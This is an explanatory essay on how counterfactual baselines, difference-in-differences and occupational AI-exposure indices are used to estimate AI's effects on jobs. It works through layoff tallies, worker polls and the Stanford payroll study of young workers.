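# Choosing counterfactual baselines when attributing societal harms to AI

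## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Any claim that AI has put people out of work, widened the gap between high and low wages, spread false beliefs or weakened a skill relies on one, because it compares the world as it is with the same world without AI. Researchers cannot observe that second world, so they estimate it from people whom AI affects less, people who do not use AI, trends that were already under way, or a model, and these estimates often differ.

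For example, a Brookings review of the evidence describes work by the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations that scored high on an exposure index, which rates how much of a job's work AI could do. If the less exposed occupations are the baseline, AI seems to have done harm. But Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that the fall began in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and they argue that its timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI did harm if the baseline is the trend these occupations were already on.

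### The effect and its missing half

The causal effect of AI on some outcome is a subtraction:

effect of AI = actual outcome − outcome without AI

Both terms refer to the same people at the same time. If a town has 900 copywriters today and would have had 1,000 today without AI, the effect is −100 copywriters. We can count the 900, but we have to estimate the 1,000 because the town went through these years only once, with AI.

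More observational data does not fill the gap. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) restates a general result about causation, which is that data from a world in which nobody intervened cannot, without further assumptions, establish what an intervention would do. The paper uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations in which each variable depends on some of the others and on background factors that nobody observes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and fixing its value. Taking AI out of the world would be an intervention of this sort, so the result applies to it.

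Bellot and colleagues give a medical example in which a system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They write down two sets of equations that generate exactly the same patient records, then suppose that a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Under one set of equations, the average outcome is now 0.8 with treatment B and 0.2 with treatment A. Under the other, it is 0.4 with B and 0.8 with A. A doctor with unlimited records from before the second drug could not tell which set was true. The records still narrow B's advantage over A to somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. To get a single number from a range like that, a researcher has to make an assumption, and most arguments about baselines are about which assumption to make.

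### Four choices

Every baseline requires the analyst to choose a comparison group and a treatment date, decide what to hold constant, and judge what would have taken AI's place.

The comparison group is the set of people, jobs, firms or places less affected by AI that is used to estimate what would have happened without it. It can mislead through selection, which occurs when those who adopt AI already differed from those who do not. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup data in which 62 percent of laid-off workers were not AI users. Using AI may protect a job, or people who use AI may tend to work for firms that were doing well anyway. A comparison group can also mislead through spillover, which occurs when AI affects the comparison group itself. For example, copywriters who lose their work to a chatbot may compete for jobs that were assumed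 to be unaffected by AI.

The treatment date is when a study starts counting AI as present, and many researchers use ChatGPT's release. Setting the date too early attributes to AI changes that had other causes, while setting it too late puts part of AI's effect in the "before" period and shrinks the estimate. Any single date is a simplification because firms have adopted AI gradually. In the Census Bureau data that Brookings cites, fewer than one in five firms were using it in any capacity.

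Whether to hold a variable constant depends on whether it is a confounder or a channel. A confounder is another cause that affects both AI exposure or use and the outcome. Brookings lists several ways in which exposed and unexposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Researchers who ignore these differences may attribute their effects to AI. A channel is a step through which AI affects the outcome, so it should be left free to vary. If employers respond to AI by opening fewer vacancies, comparing only employers with equal numbers of vacancies leaves out part of AI's effect. The choice is harder when a variable is partly both. A firm's revenue, for example, may reflect both the state of the economy and AI's effects on the firm's customers.

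The remaining choice, which researchers discuss least, is what to assume people would have done without the AI. A call centre that could not buy a chatbot might keep all its staff, but it might also install an ordinary phone menu or send the calls to a cheaper country. The chatbot eliminated many jobs if the centre would otherwise have kept all its staff, but it may have eliminated hardly any if the centre would have done one of the other two.

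### Difference-in-differences

A standard way of turning such choices into a number is difference-in-differences, the change in an affected group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Take an invented town with 1,000 copywriters, whose work AI can largely do, and 1,000 care assistants, whose work it mostly cannot. Two years after the treatment date the town has 900 copywriters and 1,040 care assistants. The formula gives

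(900 − 1,000) − (1,040 − 1,000) = −100 − 40 = −140

The estimated loss is 140 copywriting jobs, which is more than the 100 that disappeared. The extra 40 are jobs the town would have gained if copywriting had grown as care work did. This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed equally without AI. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Researchers can only look at how the two groups were changing before AI and judge whether the assumption is plausible.

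Suppose they find that in the two years before the treatment date, the number of copywriters fell from 1,050 to 1,000, while the number of care assistants rose from 970 to 1,000. This is a pre-trend, a difference in how the groups were changing before AI could have had an effect. The number of copywriters was falling relative to the number of care assistants by 80 every two years. If that had continued, the town would now have 1,040 − 80 = 960 copywriters without AI, and the effect of AI would be 900 − 960 = −60.

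| Baseline for the copywriters | Copywriters without AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Their own number before AI | 1,000 | −100 |
| The care assistants' growth | 1,040 | −140 |
| The care assistants' growth, less the earlier drift | 960 | −60 |

The last row uses the most information, but it is not necessarily the best estimate, because it makes its own assumption, that the drift would have continued. If the earlier losses came from the closure of one large advertising agency, they were over by the treatment date, and −140 is the better estimate. If they came from a slump that was getting worse, even −60 is too large a loss to attribute to AI.

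Spillover causes a different problem. In the version without a pre-trend, 30 of the 40 additional care assistants might be former copywriters who filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. Without AI, care work would then have grown by only 10, and by parallel trends copywriting would also have grown by 10, to 1,010. So AI reduced copywriting employment by 110 and increased care employment by 30, a net loss of 80 jobs. The formula still returns −140. That is the correct relative effect, the difference between how the two groups fared, but it greatly overstates the loss as a measure of the total effect, the change for everyone together, which is usually what newspaper readers want to know.

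### From effect to harm

The most familiar philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, has the same form as the subtraction above. It holds that an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. Under this account, a copywriter who loses her job to AI but moves into one she likes better has not been harmed. A graduate has been harmed if AI led a firm not to advertise a post he would have been hired for, even though he can't point to anything that happened to him.

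The account runs into difficulty when another cause would have produced the same loss. For example, a publisher might buy an image generator and dismiss its illustrator, when a shortage of money would otherwise have made it close the art department on the same day. The illustrator would have been no better off without the generator, so on this account the generator did not harm her, even though it replaced her. The problem is worse if the generator and the shortage of money both led to her dismissal and each was enough alone. The account then implies that neither harmed her, because removing only one of them would not have saved her job.

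Defenders of the account can reply that if the department would have closed three months later anyway, the generator still harmed her by costing her three months' pay. This is fair, but it helps only when the rival cause arrives late. They can also treat the causes as a set and say that together they harmed her, because she would have been better off if neither had occurred. That seems right too, though it leaves open how much of the harm to attribute to each. Another option is to give up the comparison and ask which process actually led to the dismissal. This fits the ordinary thought that the generator took her job, but it fits much less well with the graduate and the unadvertised post, where there is no dismissal to trace.

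The problem matters for the study of AI because chatbots spread in the same years that interest rates rose and firms cut staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. Some of the lost jobs probably had two causes, each sufficient on its own. A well-built statistical baseline doesn't count those jobs as lost to AI, since they would have disappeared anyway. That is correct for a legislator who wants to know how many jobs a restriction on AI would have saved, but much less clearly correct for a court deciding what the publisher owes the illustrator.

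### Why "AI did it" is not a baseline

Employers announce why they are cutting jobs, and workers have views about why they lost theirs, but these accounts are not a substitute for a baseline.

The best-known count of the reasons employers give for job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026) for July, employers cited AI for 112,713 of the 477,033 job cuts they had announced since January, or about 24 percent. By the *Challenger Report* for November, total cuts for the year had reached 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers had cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21 percent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief.

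Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the July figure reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. Reading it as the number of jobs that AI destroyed implicitly adopts a baseline. That reading makes two implausible assumptions, that none of the 112,713 cuts would have happened without AI and that AI had nothing to do with any of the other 364,320.

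Employers also have motives to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says in the July report that naming AI can win over investors but put off current and future employees, and that companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. He expects them to become more careful again as regulation takes shape. Brookings adds that chief executives can take more pride in blaming layoffs on AI than in admitting they over-hired after the pandemic. The bias may therefore change direction over time, so no fixed correction will remove it.

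The monthly figures also vary suspiciously widely. In its May edition, Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that AI's share of announced cuts had risen from 7 percent in January to 40 percent in May, when employers cited it for 38,579 cuts. In November they cited it for 20,992, more than sixteen times October's number according to CFi.CN, which puts October below 1,320. AI's real effect on employment is unlikely to have fallen by more than nine-tenths between May and October and then regained over half of that loss in a month. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies like to give for cuts, would explain the pattern better.

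Counts of AI layoffs also differ in what they include. Visa announced a 7 percent staff reduction and tied it to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas put those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger filed the case under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category that held 20,219 cuts in 2025. Roger Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a count of technology layoffs, is broader. It includes cuts made to fund investment in AI as well as cuts that replace people with it. These two kinds of cut require different baselines. A worker dismissed to pay for data centres might have kept her job if the firm had spent less on AI, even if no AI system can do her work.

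The tally isn't evidence that AI is harmless, either. Total announced job cuts through July 2026 were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, but 2025 is a poor baseline because government employers announced 292,294 cuts in its first seven months, compared with 20,752 in the same months of 2026. Without government employers in either year, the fall is about 11 percent.

Workers have less reason than employers to flatter investors, but they also know less. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults in the summer of 2026. In his account of the poll, Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent had landed a role that AI created and 9 percent had won a promotion linked to AI. Some of these promotions and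 job losses would have happened without AI, so subtracting the 3 percent from the combined 15 percent would not establish a net gain.

*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay, converts the three percent to roughly 4.9 million people, with sampling error alone allowing anything from 3.4 to 6.5 million. Employers cited AI for 184,538 cuts between 2023 and July 2026, by Challenger's count. Some gap is expected because Challenger counts only announced cuts, but workers' reports exceed employers' by a factor of more than 25. Another 3 to 4 percent of respondents were not sure whether AI had cost them a job, which seems sensible, since most people learn from their employer why they were dismissed.

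Dixon's poll also sampled only adults in work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. And no survey of this kind can count the jobs that employers never advertised. When a firm stops hiring juniors because a chatbot drafts its reports, there is no layoff announcement for Challenger to count and no dismissed worker for Dixon to poll, yet a few years of this can shrink an occupation just as redundancies do. To find those missing jobs, researchers need a comparison group and records of whole workforces, such as the payroll data in which Stanford economists have followed young workers in exposed occupations.

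## Scoring how exposed jobs are to AI

To compare jobs that AI affects with jobs it doesn't, researchers first have to decide which are which. Most use an exposure index, which scores occupations on either what AI could do or what people already use it for. They treat high-scoring occupations as the affected group and low-scoring ones as the comparison group, so any scoring errors carry over into the baseline.

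### From a list of tasks to a score

Most indices start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. The best-known index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations without lowering quality.

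A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, as with translating a text or summarising a medium-length document. Other tasks need extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own records. The remaining tasks, such as repairing a machine, are unexposed. If an occupation has N tasks, of which D are directly exposed and S need extra software, it gets three scores:

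alpha = D / N

beta = (D + ½S) / N

zeta = (D + S) / N

Eloundou and colleagues mostly use beta. In many of their calculations, they give tasks that O\*NET marks as core to a job twice the weight of supplemental ones.

Court reporters produce the official written record of a hearing. Six of the tasks listed for them in O\*NET OnLine's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* are enough to show the method. The tasks have equal weight, and the ratings are one reasonable reading of the 2023 rules.

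| Task | Rating | Points towards beta |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread transcripts for spelling | Direct | 1 |
| Transcribe recorded proceedings in a set format | Needs software | 0.5 |
| Caption meetings or events live | Needs software | 0.5 |
| Read back earlier testimony on request | Needs software | 0.5 |
| Ask speakers to clarify inaudible statements | None | 0 |
| Log and store exhibits | None | 0 |

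Beta is 2.5 / 6, or 0.42, while alpha is 0.17 and zeta is 0.67.

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the tasks, and GPT-4 rated court reporters as much more exposed than people did. It gave them an alpha of 92.9 percent and a beta of 96.4 percent, which match an occupation with fourteen tasks, thirteen directly exposed and one exposed only with added software (13/14 and 13.5/14). These scores seem too high for people who spend much of their day listening in a courtroom, since the rating rules described a model that takes in and produces only text.

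The half weight in beta is a convention. It allows for the cost of building the extra software, but no data can show that half is the right allowance. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculated the GPT-4 scores with different weights and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. It found 5.5 million when tasks needing extra software counted for nothing, 36.2 million when they counted half and 74.1 million when they counted fully.

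The choice of rater matters too. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed in 80.8 percent of cases, but each gave that label to only about one task in seven, and two raters labeling tasks at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22, but it was 0.59 for beta. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

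Exposure scores can change greatly depending on which AI model does the rating. For *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply the same rules to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. Yin reports in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model.

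Researchers could rely less on opinion by testing what AI can do. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) are giving AI systems more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET and asking workers from the relevant jobs to judge the results. They have collected over 17,000 judgements and find that performance is high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks. These tests are better evidence of capability than a rater's guess, though they leave out work that isn't text-based.

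### Scores from abilities and from use

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an index from abilities instead of tasks. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026, they asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities people need at work. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities that respondents linked to AI. The abilities O\*NET lists for court reporters include oral comprehension and the ability to recognise speech, which are close to things AI does, and finger dexterity, which is not.

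This method avoids thousands of guesses about tasks, but an ability can be related to AI without AI being able to do the work. The two approaches score occupations similarly. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, finds a correlation of 0.83 between the ability-based score and a language-model score. But Eloundou and colleagues found little relation between Felten's scores and their own after controlling for several older measures of automation. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the broad divide between desk work and manual work, which all these measures reflect.

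Other indices use records of what people do with AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a score called observed exposure. The score draws on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and on requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues rated it at least 0.5. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. For example, a job divided equally between an automated task, an assisted task and a task that never appears in the data would score (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5.

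Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Use was far below what the 2023 ratings suggest is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, beta was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. The 2023 ratings also class authorising prescription refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude perform this task.

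Observed exposure depends partly on the older ratings. If the 2023 raters wrongly marked a task as unexposed, its score stays at zero no matter how often people use Claude for it.

At Microsoft, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They sorted what users wanted, and what Copilot did in response, into 332 kinds of work activity. An activity adds to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. The amount it adds is

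completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope × importance to the occupation

where scope is the fraction of the activity that Copilot showed it could handle. If Copilot completed 80 percent of the tasks involving some activity, showed at least moderate scope in half of the conversations, and the activity had a weight of 0.1 in the occupation, it would add 0.04. The published score averages a version for users' goals and a version for Copilot's actions. Interpreters and translators are among the occupations with the highest scores.

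### Where the indices disagree

Mouchel and colleagues also built an index of their own. Seven openly available AI models rated each task after reading recent news and research about AI and a description of working conditions in the occupation. They had to break the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time. The researchers then weighted the models' ratings to fit observed use of Claude. Some occupations moved a long way:

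| Occupation | Eloundou and colleagues, beta from GPT-4 | Mouchel and colleagues, fitted to use |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The new scores are more believable for paediatricians, who may use AI to write up a visit but still have to examine the child. The rise for paralegals also makes sense, since the 2026 rules assume a system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. But Microsoft's index gives legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, a score of only 0.06, the same as agricultural workers. Scores on the two indices aren't comparable, but rankings are, and Microsoft's index ranks legal support workers near the bottom even though the new scores put paralegals near the top. One possible reason is that legal professionals often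 use specialist products, which don't appear in Copilot's records.

The indices also differ on whether AI mainly affects well-paid people. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.13 between their score and wages. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than workers with no exposure.

Still, the broad rankings are fairly similar. The Microsoft score correlates at 0.73 with the human ratings from 2023, and the MIT index has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the GPT-4 ratings. The latter figure falls to 0.54 if tasks needing extra software are given zero weight. A comparison between programmers and roofers should hold if the index changes, but one that depends on where paralegals rank may not.

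Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of exposure index affects research results. The American think tank EIG (2025) got consistent labour-market results with five different measures. But when Yin and colleagues linked exposure to employment in US counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which AI model had rated the tasks.

BLS handles the disagreement by pooling five indices. It converts each index to percentile ranks, then takes one median across the three indices of what AI could do and another across the two based on use. It then sorts occupations into four groups, from "low" to "very high". Pooling reduces the influence of any one odd score, but it can't correct errors that all five indices share. For example, they all treat a job as a bundle of separate parts, although one part may be useless without another.

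### Who uses the chatbot

Scores based on use are also limited because a chatbot's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of the workforce but 0.7 percent of conversations. A score that weights occupations by conversations therefore reflects both what AI can do and who uses that company's product.

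Yin and Ogut ran the same employment analysis on census survey data from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the exposure score. Across ten versions, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment after 2022. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points. Business traffic, unlike consumer conversations, gave positive estimates, but these were not statistically significant.

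They then divided each occupation's score by how over-represented the occupation was on the platform. This cut the estimated employment effect by 93 percent for a score modelled on Anthropic's and by 42 percent for Microsoft's score. On the Anthropic-style score, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations.

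That correction may go too far. Programmers use Claude a lot partly because it is good at programming, and dividing by their over-representation removes this real exposure along with the effects of pricing and marketing. Yin and Ogut treat the raw and corrected figures as two ends of a range. The score they test also weights occupations by their share of conversations. In the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give for Anthropic's score, however, a task only has to pass a threshold of 100 uses, so programmers' extra conversations add nothing beyond that point. Tasks from occupations that rarely use Claude may still never reach the threshold.

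Conversations are also hard to match to jobs. Yin and Ogut cite work by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fell under the task "edit written materials or documents". Only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include that task. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email can therefore look like an editor in the data.

Massenkoff and McCrory checked their score against BLS projections of each occupation's growth to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. This is weaker support for the score than it seems, because BLS consulted exposure scores when it made its projections, first Felten's and later those of Eloundou and colleagues. BLS's use of those scores can't fully explain the link, since the 2023 ratings alone show no such link with projected growth. But Yin and Ogut found that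 correcting for who uses the platform removed 45 percent of the association.

### The case for using an index anyway

The best argument for an exposure index is that researchers can set it before they see what happens to jobs. Ratings from 2023, for example, cannot have been influenced by job losses in 2025. If researchers instead chose the affected occupations by looking for those that had shrunk, they would conclude that AI had done harm, whatever the real cause.

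An exposure index also avoids some of the selection bias in comparing users with non-users. A company's performance may affect whether it adopts AI, but has much less influence on the tasks that make up an occupation.

Indices also cover almost the whole economy. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* says that detailed measurements of how workers use AI and how employers introduce it do not exist, and defends exposure scores as a useful but imperfect substitute. Researchers can combine the scores with employment records to look for hires that were never made, which layoff counts and polls miss. Brookings notes that researchers can also combine the scores with data on where people live and work to anticipate which places AI might affect most.

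A fixed index goes out of date. The 2023 rules described a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and did not know recent facts. Cohere (2026), an AI company, warns that policy analyses still use these scores, which describe particular systems at one moment. If AI has since spread into occupations with low scores, the comparison group includes workers affected by AI, and the estimated difference will usually be too small.

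Usage data is more current but is not fixed in advance. Yin and Ogut report that 41.8 percent of occupations in the Claude data moved to a different quartile of the exposure ranking within fourteen months. Heavy displacement could also make an occupation look less exposed, because workers who lose their jobs to AI stop using chatbots for that work.

### What a score leaves out

Even a perfect exposure score would not be an estimate of harm, because the number of jobs lost also depends on how many companies adopt AI and how much customers buy. Suppose the copywriters in the previous section's invented town spend half their hours on tasks that AI can do in half the time. Their exposure is 0.5, and a company that adopts AI needs 75 percent as many hours to produce the same amount of copy. If every company adopts it and customers order no more copy than before, the town needs 750 of its 1,000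 copywriters. If only companies employing a fifth of the copywriters adopt it and orders stay the same, the town needs 950. If every company adopts it and lower prices lead customers to order 50 percent more copy, the town needs 1,000 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1,125.

The score is 0.5 in every case because it does not account for adoption or demand. It also has no baseline, so it cannot show how many copywriters the town would have had without AI.

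del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of this research, make a similar criticism. They say that exposure measures show whether automation is technically feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast it happens. They also conclude that it is unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

The same score can describe a job that AI replaces or one that it assists. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. BLS says that its categories do not distinguish automation from assistance and are not forecasts of employment, wages or adoption. For example, customer service representatives and computer programmers are both near the top of Anthropic's ranking, but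 TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that BLS expects computers to take over more customer service while computer and mathematical employment grows by 7 percent.

It isn't obvious how much exposure is enough to affect employment. Massenkoff and McCrory mention a theory in which jobs disappear only once AI has reached all of their tasks, because an employer still needs someone to do the rest. They also cite work suggesting that exposure reduces demand for workers less when it is concentrated in a few tasks than when the same amount is spread evenly, a difference that an average score doesn't capture.

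Earlier estimates of jobs at risk had the same gap. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Experts labelled the occupations they were most confident about, and a statistical model estimated the probability of automation for the rest. The figure was an estimate of what machines might become able to do, though many people read it as a forecast of job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the AI tools of the 2010s did not have widespread effects on employment.

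Massenkoff and McCrory describe a similar case with offshoring. In 2009, the economist Alan Blinder and colleagues identified roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. This is a good reason not to read vulnerability as a prediction of decline. Offshoring may still have eliminated jobs, though, because those occupations might have grown even faster without it.

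To estimate AI's effects from exposure scores, researchers have to compare outcomes for exposed and unexposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory do this with a monthly US household survey, comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have no observed exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a gap of around one percentage point, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

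Massenkoff and McCrory did find signs of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25. The share of young people starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2 percent a month, while the share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, beginning in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, young people entered exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such drop. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education, and that surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

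The two groups also may not have moved in parallel without AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, 17.4 percent of the most exposed workers had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who were more likely to have jobs they had to do in person.

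## The case for comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected the American labour market in the same years as chatbots. Comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones is a simple way to remove such influences, because subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels out anything that affects both equally.

### What the subtraction removes

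The change in each group's employment is a sum of several influences:

change in exposed jobs = shared shocks + effect of AI + other shocks to exposed jobs

change in less exposed jobs = shared shocks + other shocks to less exposed jobs

If a weak economy eliminates 5 percent of jobs in both groups and AI eliminates another 8 percent in the exposed group, employment falls by 13 percent in the exposed group and 5 percent in the less exposed group. The 8-point difference is the effect of AI. The researcher does not have to know how weak the economy was, or even list the shared shocks. But the answer is right only if the other shocks change employment by the same percentage in both groups (the parallel trends assumption) and AI has no effect on the less exposed group.

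Adding a comparison by age makes the argument stronger. If investors stop funding software companies, programmers lose work but care assistants do not, so the simple subtraction would wrongly count the slump as an effect of AI. The slump should hurt programmers of 45 as well as those of 24, however. A researcher can therefore calculate

(young exposed − young less exposed) − (older exposed − older less exposed)

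where each term is a group's change in employment. This is called a triple difference. It removes shocks to exposed occupations that affect all ages equally, and also shocks to young people that affect all occupations equally, such as employers becoming wary of beginners. Any remaining cause must particularly affect young people in exposed jobs. AI is a natural suspect, since it is good at the textbook knowledge that beginners bring and worse at what people learn through experience. But if AI also makes experienced workers more valuable, the subtraction adds their gain to young people's loss.

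### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorts occupations into quintiles of AI exposure, using the GPT-4 beta scores that Eloundou and colleagues published.

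Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would stand at 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

or 19 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

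The 19 percent measures the fall in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, so the number of missing jobs it implies depends on how many young people moved from one group to the other because of AI. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57 percent of this age group's jobs in November 2022, or 570 of every 1,000. By June 2026, those 570 jobs had fallen to about 507, while the 430 less exposed jobs had grown to about 473. If the less exposed jobs would have grown just as much without AI, the exposed jobs should have grown at the same rate, to 627, and 120 are missing. But some young people who could not find exposed jobs probably took less exposed ones. If they account for all 43 of the extra less exposed jobs, neither group would have grown without AI, and the net loss is only 20 jobs. That is unlikely, because employment grew in every older age group, but the true figure could be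 well below 120.

The researchers have also changed their headline measure. The first version of the study reported a 13 percent relative decline with data to July 2025, and a later version reported 16 percent with data to September. Both figures came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so that a company cutting staff of every kind would not count as evidence about AI. The 19 percent figure is not adjusted in this way. On the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 points since then, rather than the 6 points suggested by comparing 13 percent with 19.

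Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. It avoids a regression, but it still depends on their choice of exposure index, starting month and cutoff between exposed and less exposed occupations.

The researchers also call their results descriptive, not causal. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the gap. They note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some differences in trend predate ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

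### Why the pattern may point to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless think AI may be playing a meaningful part, mainly because of which workers saw employment weaken and in which jobs. For each age group, they compared employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles. They also estimated how growth varied with the way people use AI, drawing on Anthropic's split between conversations in which Claude replaces a person's work (which the researchers call automation) and those in which it assists. The last column below gives the difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more automation.

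| Age | Most exposed quintile minus least exposed (percentage points) | Per standard deviation of automation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 |

In the middle column, only the figure for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. Subtracting the figure for workers aged 35 to 40 from the youngest group's figure gives a triple difference of −18.0 points. A slump in office work as a whole could produce this pattern only if it left nearly everyone over 30 unaffected.

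The automation result is more specific because the regression also includes overall use of Claude and assisting use, to test whether the kind of use matters when the amount is equal. Assisting use has no clear association with employment for the youngest workers and is associated with slightly faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49. With more recent data from Anthropic, the automation figure for the youngest workers changes only slightly, to −8.4. Higher interest rates would not obviously reduce employment more in jobs where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot.

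The comparison could still be confounded. The tasks that people hand over completely tend to be well defined and easy to check, and such tasks are also the easiest for a firm to send abroad or give to older software. If firms were already doing so, employment of beginners in those jobs might have fallen behind even without AI. Anthropic's records also date from 2025 and 2026, after employment had begun to diverge, so they were not fixed in advance.

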